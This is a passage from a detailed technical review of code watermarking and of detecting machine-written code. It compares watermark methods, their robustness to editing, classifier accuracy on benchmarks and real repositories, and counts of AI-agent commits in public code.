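| SWEET, by Lee and colleagues | 83.5% | Under 5% | 32.6%, and 33.4% without | The provider, who also has to supply a model for detection |
| STONE, as retested by Choi and colleagues | 42.8% or 60.4% | 1% or 5% | More than SWEET in the original tests | The provider |
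| Equivalent forms, by Choi and colleagues | 100% before editing | 0% in the tests | Equal, if every rewrite preserves behaviour | Whoever handles the code before release |
| SWaRL, by Javidnia and colleagues | AUROC of 0.73 on HumanEval and 0.91 on MBPP | No fixed rate | 58.2%, and 55.2% without, on HumanEval | The provider, who has to train and host the model |
| PromptMark, by Fahad and colleagues | 64% to 97% | 1% | 89% to 97%, and 64% to 96% without | Whoever writes the prompt |
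| SynMark, by Xu and colleagues | 80% to 89% of message bits correct | Not reported | 37.0%, and 40.2% without, on the OpenCoder model | The provider |

These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also come mostly from short, self-contained problems. Javidnia and colleagues tested single functions and left whole repositories for later work.

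Two of the methods appear to improve the code, but probably not because of their watermarks. SWaRL's training rewards the model for passing tests, which would help with or without a watermark. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained with the test reward alone.

PromptMark shows the model its failed tests and lets it try again. Even a version that allowed only one attempt solved 98% of the MBPP problems with Gemini, compared with 65% for the unmarked model. The marking prompt tells the model to use the function name from the tests, which may explain much of the gap. On HumanEval, Claude solved 96% of the problems without a mark and 94% with one. PromptMark's detection rule also requires the code to pass its tests, but someone who finds an unfamiliar file may have no tests to run.

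SynMark's accuracy of 80% to 89% per bit is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would get half the bits right. If errors were independent, all eight bits would be correct only 17% to 38% of the time, so the message would usually identify the wrong model unless the provider added error correction. Xu and colleagues tested only code that they knew to contain a message, so their results don't show how often the detector would mistakenly find one in human-written code.

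The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many files someone checks. At 1%, a scan of a million human-written files would wrongly flag 10,000. With a threshold of z = 4, it would flag about 30, if the formula's assumptions held. The benchmarks are too small to test such a low rate directly. HumanEval has 164 problems, so one false alarm among its human-written solutions is a rate of 0.6%.

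### Marks after ordinary editing

In *CODE ACROSTIC*, Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that much of SWEET's mark was in comments and other natural language rather than in code. SWEET's detector identified 87% of marked answers when it could read everything the model had written, but only 16% after they removed the natural language. EWD, another entropy-based method, fell from 87% to 21%. Prose gives a model more choice than code does, so both methods had put most of their green tokens in the prose.

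Lin and colleagues describe this as an attack, but it can easily happen by accident. The sample answer in their paper ends with an English paragraph explaining the solution. A developer who copied only the function into a file would lose the part of the mark in that paragraph.

Their own method, Code Acrostic, uses a secret list of tokens that many different tokens can follow, and marks only the token right after each of these. Without the natural language, its detection rate fell from 85% to 35%, which was still twice SWEET's rate. The model solved 51.2% of the problems with this mark and 53.0% without it. PromptMark depends less on comments because it also marks names. When Fahad and colleagues removed comments, its AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.95.

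Reformatting does not affect structural marks such as Choi and colleagues' equivalent forms, because their detector ignores spacing and comments. Renaming variables does more damage. With the shortest identifier code, their detector read the label in 98.4% of small files after four renames but only 1.6% after eight. A longer code with more error correction raised the rate after eight renames to 97.6%, but it needs larger files. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in code with SWEET's mark, the AUROC fell to about 0.8. SynMark's detector still recovered 82% to 84% of the message bits after a complete renaming.

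Restructuring the code weakens most marks further. SynMark's bit accuracy fell to 64% after changes to loops, conditions and declarations, although Xu and colleagues had trained it on the same kinds of change. STONE's AUROC on HumanEval+ fell from 0.78 to 0.66 after automatic refactoring and to 0.60 after paraphrasing. SWaRL held up better, losing 2% to 9% of its AUROC when other models refactored the code.

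A complete rewrite by a capable model removes a mark made from equivalent forms. Choi and colleagues found that the mark survived in fewer than 2% of files after four such models had rewritten them. They proved that this limit applies to every mark added to the syntax after generation, because the rewriting model makes all the choices again.

This also affects honest users, because developers often ask one agent to clean up another's work. If the second agent's provider also watermarks its code, the file may carry only the second mark. That mark would correctly identify the model that produced the final text, but not the one that designed the function.

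Someone can also forge a mark. Lee and colleagues warn that a person who worked out the green-list rules could add one provider's mark to text from elsewhere, so a detected mark does not rule out forgery. A public detector would let maintainers and corpus builders check code themselves, but it would also help people disguise where code came from. Choi and colleagues would therefore keep the keys with a detection service and limit how often anyone can query it. Maintainers would then depend on that service to answer their queries and to keep old keys for as long as the code is in use.

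### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark can also leave a trace in another model that trains on the marked output. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity. A model trained on text with an unusually high share of green tokens becomes slightly more likely to choose those tokens itself.

The bias is too weak to show up in a quick check of the new model's writing. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the model learns a preference only for sequences that it saw in marked training text. Sander and colleagues therefore look for the preference in similar text:

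1. The owner of the watermark feeds marked text into the suspect model.
2. At each position, the owner records which token the suspect model predicts next.
3. The detector counts how many of these predictions are green, using up to millions of tokens.
4. It counts each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once, and skips combinations that the model could have copied from the text in front of it.

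A model that never trained on the marked output should produce green tokens only at the chance rate. Without the fourth step, repetition and copying could make such a model appear to have trained on that output.

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. When 5% of the training text was marked, a result as strong as theirs would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The owner did not need to know which outputs the other developer had used, though knowing more made the evidence much stronger.

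This test needs the suspect model's predictions, which are available if its developer has released the weights. If the model is closed, the owner has to prompt it for new text and examine that, which gives weaker evidence. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which restates the result, the strength of the trace also depends on how robust the watermark is, how much of the training data is marked, and how the developer fine-tunes the model.

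Sander and colleagues did not test a code corpus. A trace from code would probably be weaker, because code has fewer free tokens to mark and developers edit it before it reaches a corpus. In their experiment, 5% of the training text was about 700,000 tokens. The same share of a corpus the size of The Stack v3 would be about 245 billion tokens, all of which the same provider would have to mark with the same key. A smaller share might still be detectable in so much data, but the fine-tuning experiment does not show whether it would be.

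The closest work on code, *PuzzleMark* (2026), starts from the dataset instead of the model. It lets a dataset's owner plant a watermark before release and later check whether someone trained on the data without permission. The owner chooses where to put the watermark partly by how complex the code is. Detecting a watermark planted for this purpose is easier than detecting the faint by-product of one that a provider added for another purpose, so success here would not show that ordinary marked code leaves a usable trace.

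If the effect carries over to code, a provider could show that a competitor's model was trained on the provider's output, even if the competitor kept its training data secret. The test would not identify the repositories the code came from or show whether the code had made the competitor's model worse.

### Who marks code, and who can't be made to

No major provider appears to state publicly that it watermarks the code its models generate. *SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a review of whether watermarks are ready for use, found that few commercial language models had any watermark. OpenAI built one for ChatGPT's text but decided not to use it. According to the review, the company was concerned about unclear penalties for users, and feedback suggested that people might use the service less. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues wrote that no deployed watermark could reliably identify which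 model produced a piece of code.

Dang and colleagues concluded that watermarks were not ready, because they made the models moderately to significantly less useful. This loss is easy to see in code. A slightly odd word in an essay may go unnoticed, but a provider whose model solves fewer programming problems could lose customers to a competitor that doesn't mark its output. A legal duty on every provider to mark output would reduce this disadvantage, though it is unclear whether the EU's marking duty covers code.

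Open-weight models are harder to watermark because anyone can download and run them on their own computer. A green list is part of the software that draws each token, not part of the model, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use one. The same is true of marks that depend on a prompt or on rewriting the finished code.

A developer could instead train the mark into the weights before releasing them, so the model produces marked text by itself. SWaRL does something close to this, but Javidnia and colleagues assume the provider hosts the model and users see only its output. They did not test whether the mark survives when someone else fine-tunes the model, which people routinely do with open weights. Models already released without a mark will also stay in use.

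These gaps limit what a provider's detector could find in public code, even if it worked well. If providers who use watermarks produced 60% of the machine-written code in a group of repositories, and their detectors found half of that code after ordinary editing, the detectors would find 30% of all the machine-written code there. If half of the code in those repositories were machine-written, 41% of the files without a detectable mark would still come from a model, assuming files of equal size and no false alarms.

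## Detecting machine-written code that carries no mark

Much machine-written code reaches a repository without a trailer or a detectable watermark. A classifier can still estimate whether a machine wrote it, but the error rate can change several-fold with the programming language, the kind of program or the model that wrote the code. A published score is therefore often a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on a particular repository.

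### Scoring how predictable the code is

The simplest classifiers come from research on prose. They feed the text to a language model and record the probability it gives each token. Language models tend to pick probable tokens, so a high average probability suggests that a machine wrote the text. Other versions use each token's rank among the alternatives, or the model's uncertainty at each position.

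*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three detection methods. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how much its probability under a language model falls. The fall is usually larger for machine-written text than for human text, because machine-written text already consists of tokens to which the model gave high probability. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by comparing each token with others that the model might have generated in the same place. DetectCodeGPT, made for code, adds spaces and line breaks instead of changing words, because people and models lay out code differently. These methods need no training examples, but the user has to choose a threshold above which code counts as machine-written.

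Detectors that rely on token probabilities work less well on code because tokens that the syntax or earlier code forces get a high probability whether a person or a model wrote them. These forced tokens also make code hard to watermark.

*Droid* (2025) tested several ready-made detectors on three kinds of code. Fast-DetectGPT did best, with an average F1 of 0.68, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, reached 0.57. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are machine-written, with recall, the share of machine-written items that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. A single F1 for human and machine code together is the average of the scores for the two classes, and guessing gives about 0.5 if they are equally common.

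### Training on pairs of human and machine code

A developer can instead train a classifier on labelled examples. For *Droid*, one model turned a human-written program into an instruction, and a model then wrote new code from that instruction. The two programs do the same job, so the classifier has to separate them by differences other than subject, such as names, comments, layout and structure. The training doesn't specify which differences to use, so the classifier may rely on habits specific to one language or one model.

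The *Droid* dataset has about 1.06 million samples in seven languages. The machine-written code comes from 43 models, including GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It includes no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and none of Anthropic's Claude models. Classifiers trained on the whole dataset did very well on code of the same kinds. To see how well they transferred, the researchers also trained the smaller of their two classifiers on one kind of code at a time:

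| Trained on | F1 on general software | F1 on algorithm problems | F1 on research code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Algorithm problems | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Research code | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

A classifier trained only on solutions to algorithm problems did no better than chance on ordinary software. Classifiers transferred better between languages with similar syntax. One trained only on Java scored 0.96 on C# but 0.76 on Python.

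Some of the code labelled as human may also be machine-written, because the researchers did not exclude code from the years when coding assistants were already popular. They tried to correct for this by dropping the 7% of human samples that a first classifier labelled with the least confidence, then training again. Scores rose slightly, but this step may also have removed unusual human code, which is especially important for training a classifier.

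### Edited and deliberately human-like code

*Droid* also covers code that a person and a model wrote together. In some samples, a model continued a human program after the first 10% to 85% of its lines. In others, it filled a gap in the middle or rewrote the whole program. When the larger classifier had to separate this mixed code from purely human and purely machine-written code, its average F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.89, and on research code it was 0.80. Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, since a program that is 85% human and one that is 10% human belong to the same class.

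To produce machine-written code that looks human, *Droid* told some models to write like a human and trained others on 157,000 pairs of human and machine answers to prefer the human style. GPTZero detected only 10% of this code and recognised only 53% of real human code as human. M4, a detector made for prose, detected 73% of the machine-written code but recognised only 40% of the human code. *Droid*'s larger classifier detected 92% of the machine-written code and recognised 98% of the human code.

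That classifier had been trained on code made with the same two tricks. Its result is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognize disguised code once its developers have examples of the disguise. A new disguise may still get past it.

### SemEval-2026: new languages and new kinds of program

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in which teams test language software on shared data. ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13* invited teams to detect machine-written code, citing concerns about academic integrity, hiring and software security. The contest drew heavily on *Droid*. In its main part, teams trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems, 91% of them in Python and the rest in C++ and Java. The test also included five other languages, and research and production code.

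Many detectors that had looked nearly perfect did poorly on unfamiliar code. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report an F1 of 0.99 on familiar code and 0.35 on unseen languages and kinds of program. On the unseen code, their detector found 88% of the machine-written code, but it flagged so much human code that only 22% of its flags were right. The task organisers' baseline, a trained classifier, scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing.

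The choice of threshold also mattered a great deal. The best model in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) scored 0.48 when it flagged all code to which it gave a probability above 50% of being machine-written. When it flagged only code with a probability of 100%, it scored 0.70 and came tenth of 81 entries. A maintainer without labelled test data could not have known that the ordinary 50% threshold was so bad.

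Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained their classifier partly on code in which generic words replaced all the names, text and numbers, to keep it from relying on surface details. It scored 0.99 on familiar code and 0.85 on the test, a much smaller fall, but it still flagged 24% of human-written code. Its mistakes included flagging a human's concise one-line function and accepting as human-written some GPT-4 code whose chatty comments resembled a human tutorial.

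Chauhan and Nur report 89% accuracy, but their results for human and machine code imply about 85%. Those results also imply that about half of their test code was machine-written, whereas Team Duo's figures imply at most a quarter, so the two teams may have measured their scores on different data.

In another part of the contest, entrants had to identify which of ten model families had produced the code, or whether a person had. The families included OpenAI's models, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but not Claude. Because 88.4% of the training samples were human-written, Chauhan and Nur's first classifier could reach 88.4% accuracy by calling nearly everything human. Its macro F1, which gives each of the 11 classes equal weight, was only 0.09. Skurla and colleagues reached 0.40 on a test that included new models from the same families. They give no separate score for the new models, so the result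 doesn't show how much harder those were to recognise.

Some of the researchers who built *Droid* have since made a larger test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026). It uses 77 models and adds reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In February 2026 they judged that detectors remained "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar, edited or disguised code. Even this test includes no Claude models, although Claude Code is one of the main sources of machine-written commits.

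### What happens on real repositories

*AI Code in the Wild* (December 2025) tested seven detectors made for prose. To be sure that people had written the human samples, the researchers used about 40,000 files committed to GitHub between 2008 and 2010. They then had 11 open and closed models write the same number of files for 165 programming tasks. Each detector either missed much of the machine code or flagged too much of the human code.

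The researchers combined five of the detectors. The most precise one first flagged any file to which it assigned at least 90% confidence. All five then voted on the rest, with the most precise one's vote counting double. This combination classified 71.8% of the files correctly, with a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722. Since the test had equal numbers of human and machine files, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human ones.

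Even these scores may reflect the files' age and subject as well as their authorship. The human files were about 15 years older than the machine-written ones, and web and application development made up 26% of the human files but 56% of the machine-written ones. A detector could gain or lose accuracy by responding to old libraries or to web code.

Ji and colleagues ran detectors on eight active repositories, using a copy from each October from 2021 to 2025. Nobody knows which code in them is machine-written, but little of the 2021 code could be, because coding assistants had only just appeared. DetectCodeGPT still flagged 82% of the October 2021 code in Go-github, a library maintained by Google, so nearly all of those flags must have been wrong. By 2025 the flagged share had fallen to 70% in Go-github and from 41% to 26% in Kafka, a data-streaming system, although developers' use of AI was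 growing quickly.

Ji and colleagues warn against treating the early figures as evidence of AI use. They suggest that newer models may write more like people, which would help to explain the fall. But much of what the detector flagged was test code, including 62% of a sample from Go-github and 68% of one from Pandas, a data-analysis library. The flagged tests were full of repeated blocks and fixed strings, so DetectCodeGPT was probably measuring mostly repetition. Ji and colleagues think that adding spaces barely changes the score of such code, but by the method's usual logic a small change should make the code look more human, so it remains unclear why the detector flagged it.

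One study used eight prose detectors on code comments and set their thresholds with examples from five older code models, including CodeLlama and StarCoder. Even on these examples, the detector with the best F1 wrongly flagged 32% of human comments as machine-written, and DetectGPT flagged 56%. The detectors also disagreed about the same repositories. In Jadx, seven flagged fewer than 40% of the comments and the eighth flagged more. In Act, five showed machine-written comments increasing before 2023, while three showed them decreasing.

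Averaging the eight would not fix this, because several rely on the same token probabilities and can make the same mistakes. The choice of threshold also matters. When Ji and colleagues lowered DetectCodeGPT's threshold by 20%, it flagged more than 90% of the code in every repository.

### Recognising an agent by its pull requests

Besides its code, a pull request has a title, a description and commit messages, and its changes vary in size, spread and timing. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) uses this evidence to distinguish five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The data consisted of 33,580 of their pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, and 6,618 labelled as human. A program converts each pull request into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for the same agent's requests more similar. The program then assigns a new request to the agent whose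 past requests it most resembles.

The writing around the code was far more useful than the code. On a sample balanced between the agents, titles, descriptions and commit messages gave an F1 of 0.89. Behavioural features alone, such as the length of messages and the number of files changed, gave 0.85. The code alone gave 0.59, and adding it to the other evidence did not help. Some habits are easy to see without software. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex wrote unusually short commit messages.

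An agent's text may also contain its name, a link to its session or a trailer. Ghaleb removed all of these to see how well the program could recognise each agent from its style alone:

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 with explicit markers | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
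| Claude Code | 458 | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Claude Code's large drop comes partly from how the dataset was built. Claude Code's pull requests could be found only by their trailer, so a program that reads the trailer is repeating the label. There were also few examples to learn from. The score of 0.446 is the fairer estimate of how recognisable Claude Code was without its markers, and it is too low for most uses.

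Markers can also distort features that seem unrelated to them. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reported an F1 of 97.2% and listed multi-line commit messages as a distinctive sign of Codex. In *AgenTag*, however, Codex is distinctive for how little it writes, and Claude Code writes the most structured messages. The earlier method could show that a feature was important but not whether an agent scored high or low on it. Trailers also skewed the results by making short messages longer. They raised the share of Devin's commit messages with several lines from 28% to 84%.

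The agents' habits also change over time. When Ghaleb trained the program on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest, F1 without markers fell to 0.71 for Devin, 0.65 for Cursor and 0.43 for Claude Code. These changes happened within about seven months, and the agents have changed a great deal since then.

The program separated agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 using all the evidence and 0.85 using only the title and description. The text-only version scored 0.81 on repositories it had not seen in training. Some apparent mistakes were probably correct, because 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests contained an explicit sign of AI use, including 14 of the 40 that the program ranked as most agent-like.

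Since the code adds so little, the program mainly detects who wrote the description. A developer who writes code by hand and asks an agent to summarise it could be mistaken for an agent. An agent's code could pass as human if a developer writes a short description of it, or if the agent's instructions tell it to write plainly. The method also does not work on a training corpus of bare files, which has no pull requests.

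### How often a flag is right

How much to trust a flag depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of items that are machine-written.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written pull requests and 5% of human-written ones. If a project receives 1,000 pull requests and 67 are machine-written, the detector correctly flags 60 and wrongly flags 47, so only 56% of its flags are right. If 500 were machine-written, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 25, so 95% of its flags would be right.

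The general formula is

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here, s is the share of machine-written items the detector finds, f is its false-positive rate, and p is the base rate. The table applies the formula to this example and to three of the published results.

| Detector | Machine-written code found | Human code wrongly flagged | Flags that are right if 6.7% is machine-written | If 50% is |
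|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90% | 5% | 56% | 95% |
| *Droid*'s larger classifier, on human-like code | 92% | 2% | 77% | 98% |
| Chauhan and Nur's classifier, on the SemEval test | 94% | 24% | 22% | 80% |
| The combination in *AI Code in the Wild* | 72% | 29% | 15% | 72% |

*Droid*'s figures come from code that resembles its training data, so they are probably the most optimistic of the four.

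The detector in the example could be good enough for filtering a corpus. If half the files are machine-written, removing everything it flags would reduce that share to about 10%, but would also remove 5% of the human code. A single mistake harms nobody, and the builder can inspect a sample of the discarded files to see whether they are mostly tests or mostly in one language.

The same detector isn't reliable enough to justify accusing a contributor of submitting machine-written code. If 6.7% of the code were machine-written, 44% of the accusations would be false. Even if half of it were, 5% of the accusations would be false, and a contributor can't easily prove that they wrote something themselves.

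Repeated flags don't rule out false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written pull requests and its errors are independent, an honest contributor who submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because someone who writes very concise code, or fills in a tidy template for every description, may set off the detector again and again. A 5% error rate could mean that everyone is occasionally flagged, or that one honest contributor in twenty nearly always is. A maintainer can reasonably use a flag as a reason to ask how someone made a change, but should not reject the change or ban the person because of it.

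### Checking a detector before using it

Several patterns suggest that a detector is responding to something other than authorship:

- It flags much of the code that people wrote before coding models existed.
- Its scores rise or fall with file length. When Chauhan and Nur cut their classifier's input from 512 tokens to 64, its F1 on familiar code fell from 0.99 to 0.95.
- It flags far more code in one language, or far more tests than other files, and the project's history offers no explanation.
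- Running an automatic formatter changes its answer, although the author is the same.
- A small change in the threshold greatly changes the share of code that it flags.
- Its results move in the opposite direction to those of another detector on the same files.

Each of these needs an explanation before anyone relies on the detector's results, but none proves the detector useless. People may really use AI more for tests, for example.

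A maintainer or corpus builder can test a detector on a new repository as follows:

1. Collect at least 300 files from the repository that nobody has changed since 2020, and run the detector on them. The share that it flags is an estimate of its false-positive rate. If it flags none of the 300, the true rate for such files is probably below 1%.
2. Add some recent code that people are known to have written without AI, such as work by volunteers who agreed to record how they made it. Old files alone could hide errors caused by newer libraries and styles.
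3. Have the agents that contributors actually use carry out real tasks from the project, with current models. Run the detector on the results both before and after a developer has edited them in the usual way.
4. Compare the error rates by language, file length and type of file. An acceptable average can hide a very bad result for one group.
5. Reformat the samples, remove the comments, rename some variables and run the detector again.
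6. Choose the threshold from these samples before looking at the code in question, then see how much the results change if it moves by 20% in either direction.
7. Put the measured error rates into the formula with a low and a high guess for the base rate. If the use would be unacceptable at either one, choose a different use or a different detector.

Test samples for a detector that reads pull requests should include descriptions and commit messages, with all trailers, links and tool names removed. If these identifiers remain, the test may measure only how well the detector recognizes them. The whole test needs repeating when contributors switch to a new agent or model.

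## Measuring how much public code is machine-written

Recent estimates of how much public code is machine-written range from under 7% to more than 70%. Errors explain some of this gap, but most of it exists because researchers count different things. They may count commits, functions or whole projects, and some may look only at projects that already show signs of AI use.

### Four kinds of trace

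The broadest count is the census of 180 million repositories by Khosravani and Mockus. Their source was World of Code, an archive that covers GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and smaller sites. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, and grouped copies of the same project so that its history would not count twice. They looked for four kinds of trace:

- An agent's own account in the author field. OpenHands had 7,972 such commits in the 2024 snapshot.
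- A signature in the commit message, such as Claude Code's trailer.
- A suffix on the developer's name. Aider's suffix led to 355 developers and 25,215 commits in the 2024 snapshot, although only four projects contained Aider's settings file.
- A settings or instruction file. Copilot's instructions were in 92,276 projects in 2024, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

The commit count for Claude Code depends heavily on which trace is used. Of its 850,157 marked commits in the October 2025 snapshot, only 28,154 came from its own account, so a search for the account alone would miss 97% of them. Claude Code ranks second among agents by the full count, behind Copilot's autonomous agent with 1,127,201 commits, but would rank fifth if only commits from its account were counted.

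Khosravani and Mockus then checked nearly 500 matches by hand:

| Trace | Correct matches, October 2025 | Correct matches, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent account | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Settings file | Not checked | 92.0% |

Some of the samples were small. The April 2026 sample had only 38 name matches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. Some of the wrong matches were people named Claude.

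The 75% figure for signatures covers several agents, so it may not apply to Claude Code. If it did, Claude Code would have about 640,000 marked commits instead of 850,157. That would still be more than 20 times the account figure, so the large undercount is a safer conclusion than the exact total.

An incomplete search rule can distort a count more than false matches do. In the October 2025 snapshot, the phrase "Generated by Replit" matched only four commits. When Khosravani and Mockus added Replit's other mark, a trailer that begins "Replit-Commit-Author", the count rose to 312,705.

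Settings files are easy to miscount because each edit creates a new version. The April 2026 snapshot had 888,177 occurrences of Claude's files, but they came from only 21,078 projects. Of those projects, 63.6% also had a commit with Claude's account or signature. Developers in the rest may have used Claude without marking their commits, or added the file and never used the tool. The paper also reports that Copilot's count more than doubled from 92,276 to 211,166, but the first number is a count of projects and the second is a count of file occurrences.

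### Commits and pull requests

Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

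Codex is by far the largest agent by pull requests, but its work is rarely identifiable in commits. Khosravani and Mockus explain that its work usually enters a project through squash merges, which erase the agent's trace. This may be only part of the reason, because they found no Codex account in any commit. If Codex's original commits had no signature either, squash merges can't explain why the trace is missing.

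Claude Code's count is low for a different reason. Its workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, two months after the period AIDev covers ended, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026).

Searches of commit traces and pull requests also find different repositories. For the period AIDev covers, commit traces identified 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, and a count based on pull requests would have missed 79% of them. AIDev included 84,704 repositories that used Codex, and the commit search found only 37 of these.

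Pull requests also include code that projects never accepted. Robbes and colleagues cite a tracking site's merge rates for October 2025, which were 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Copilot opens draft pull requests early and revises them in public, and its rate was 93.1% with drafts excluded.

The kind of work that agents appear to do depends on whether pull requests or commits are examined. Devin's work can be identified in both. Among its changes with a recognisable type, 45% of pull requests added features, compared with 21% of commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different sets of repositories, but the difference is large.

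### Denominators

Khosravani and Mockus report that agents' share of activity rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These percentages cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one commit credited to an agent in the April 2026 snapshot, and they exclude conventional bots.

The 6.7% is a share of commits in the selected projects only, so converting it into a figure for all public code requires knowing how much of the activity took place in those projects. The marked share of all public commits in March would be about 3.4% if the selected projects made half of those commits, and 0.7% if they made a tenth.

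The census is also a weak measure of growth between snapshots. Claude Code had 850,157 marked commits in the October 2025 snapshot and 886,122 in the April 2026 snapshot. The paper labels these totals cumulative, but it also treats the second as covering only December 2025 to April 2026.

If the totals are cumulative, Claude Code added only about 36,000 marked commits between the snapshots. If they cover separate periods, it made about 177,000 marked commits a month in the second period. Khosravani and Mockus found no commits in both sets, which supports separate periods. But the totals for Replit, Aider and Google's agent Jules changed by 3% or less, which would be an odd coincidence if the periods were separate. Each new snapshot also covers more repositories than the last and lacks many of the most recent commits.

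Counting projects gives a much higher figure. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents in 71.83% of 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and in 26.46% of 127,670 older projects. A project counts even if its only trace is one instruction file and people wrote all its code.

The sample included only projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. A new project can reach those thresholds more easily with an agent, so the sample may overrepresent agent users, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge.

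They also report that agents made over 20% of the commits in more than 40% of the new projects. That 40% appears to cover only projects with agent files. It can't be a share of all the new projects, because about 28% of those had no trace of any kind, while the same breakdown puts only 23.0% of projects in the group with no marked commits.

More recent counts are narrower. In an October 2026 count, 10% of changes in Linux 7.3 had an Assisted-by trailer, but that figure covers only one project, which has its own disclosure rule.

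### Estimating from the code itself

A classifier can count unmarked machine-written code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one on Python functions. Most of the human-written examples dated from 2018, before capable coding models existed. For the machine-written examples, models wrote new versions of the same functions from descriptions, much as in *Droid*.

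They applied the classifier only to functions in which a GitHub commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of such functions by US developers in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The version published in the journal Science, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), gives the US share as 29%.

The share of functions that a classifier flags includes false alarms and omits the machine-written functions that it misses. Daniotti and colleagues correct for both:

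estimated share = (d − f) / (s − f)

Here, d is the share of functions that the classifier flags, f is its false-positive rate, and s is the share of machine-written functions that it finds. Suppose it flags 34% of all functions, finds 90% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones. The estimated machine-written share is then 30%. With the same 34% flagged, the estimate would be 25% if the false-positive rate were 15%, and 34% if it were 5%.

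Daniotti and colleagues took both error rates from their labelled examples, but a classifier's errors often change on unfamiliar code. Their estimate may be too high if changes in people's Python style since 2018 have raised the false-positive rate, or too low if developers' edits make generated functions harder to recognise. The estimate for the US in 2020 was 0%, which is reassuring about older code but doesn't test the classifier on human code from 2024.

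The 29% and the 6.7% can both be right. Daniotti and colleagues' estimate of 29% covers new or mostly rewritten functions in one language, from developers in one country. It also includes code that people pasted from a chatbot or accepted from autocomplete, which usually leaves no trace in a commit. Claude Code and Codex had not yet launched in December 2024, so a search for agents' marks would have missed most of this code.

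### Comments that credit AI

Some developers say in a comment that AI wrote the code next to it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT", built from six linking words and the names of 11 tools. They found 44,616 candidate files from before 2026.

They then used rules, a language model and some manual labelling to remove irrelevant matches, such as programs that call ChatGPT but were not written by it. This left 19,816 files in 12,749 commits. Hand checks found that AI was involved in 88 of 100 files the rules had accepted and 85 of 100 the language model had accepted. The results of an earlier search by Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, shrank even more, from 82,413 hits to 10,387 files, because most hits were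 duplicates or text documents.

Mao and colleagues compare functions and files that AI probably wrote with code of similar length from the same repositories, written before each repository's first known AI commit. They do not estimate what share of public code is machine-written. Most structural differences were tiny. The AI code had less duplication across files (13% against 27%) and triggered fewer warnings from CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws and other defects (10.0 per thousand lines against 13.6). It also had more comments, but this may be partly because the search could find only code with a comment.

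Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI code were smaller than human ones. In the newer projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, agents' commits were larger, with a median of 42 added lines against 29 for human commits. Both results may be right, because someone who credits ChatGPT in a comment may have pasted in one function, while an agent may write a whole feature.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
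|---|---|---|
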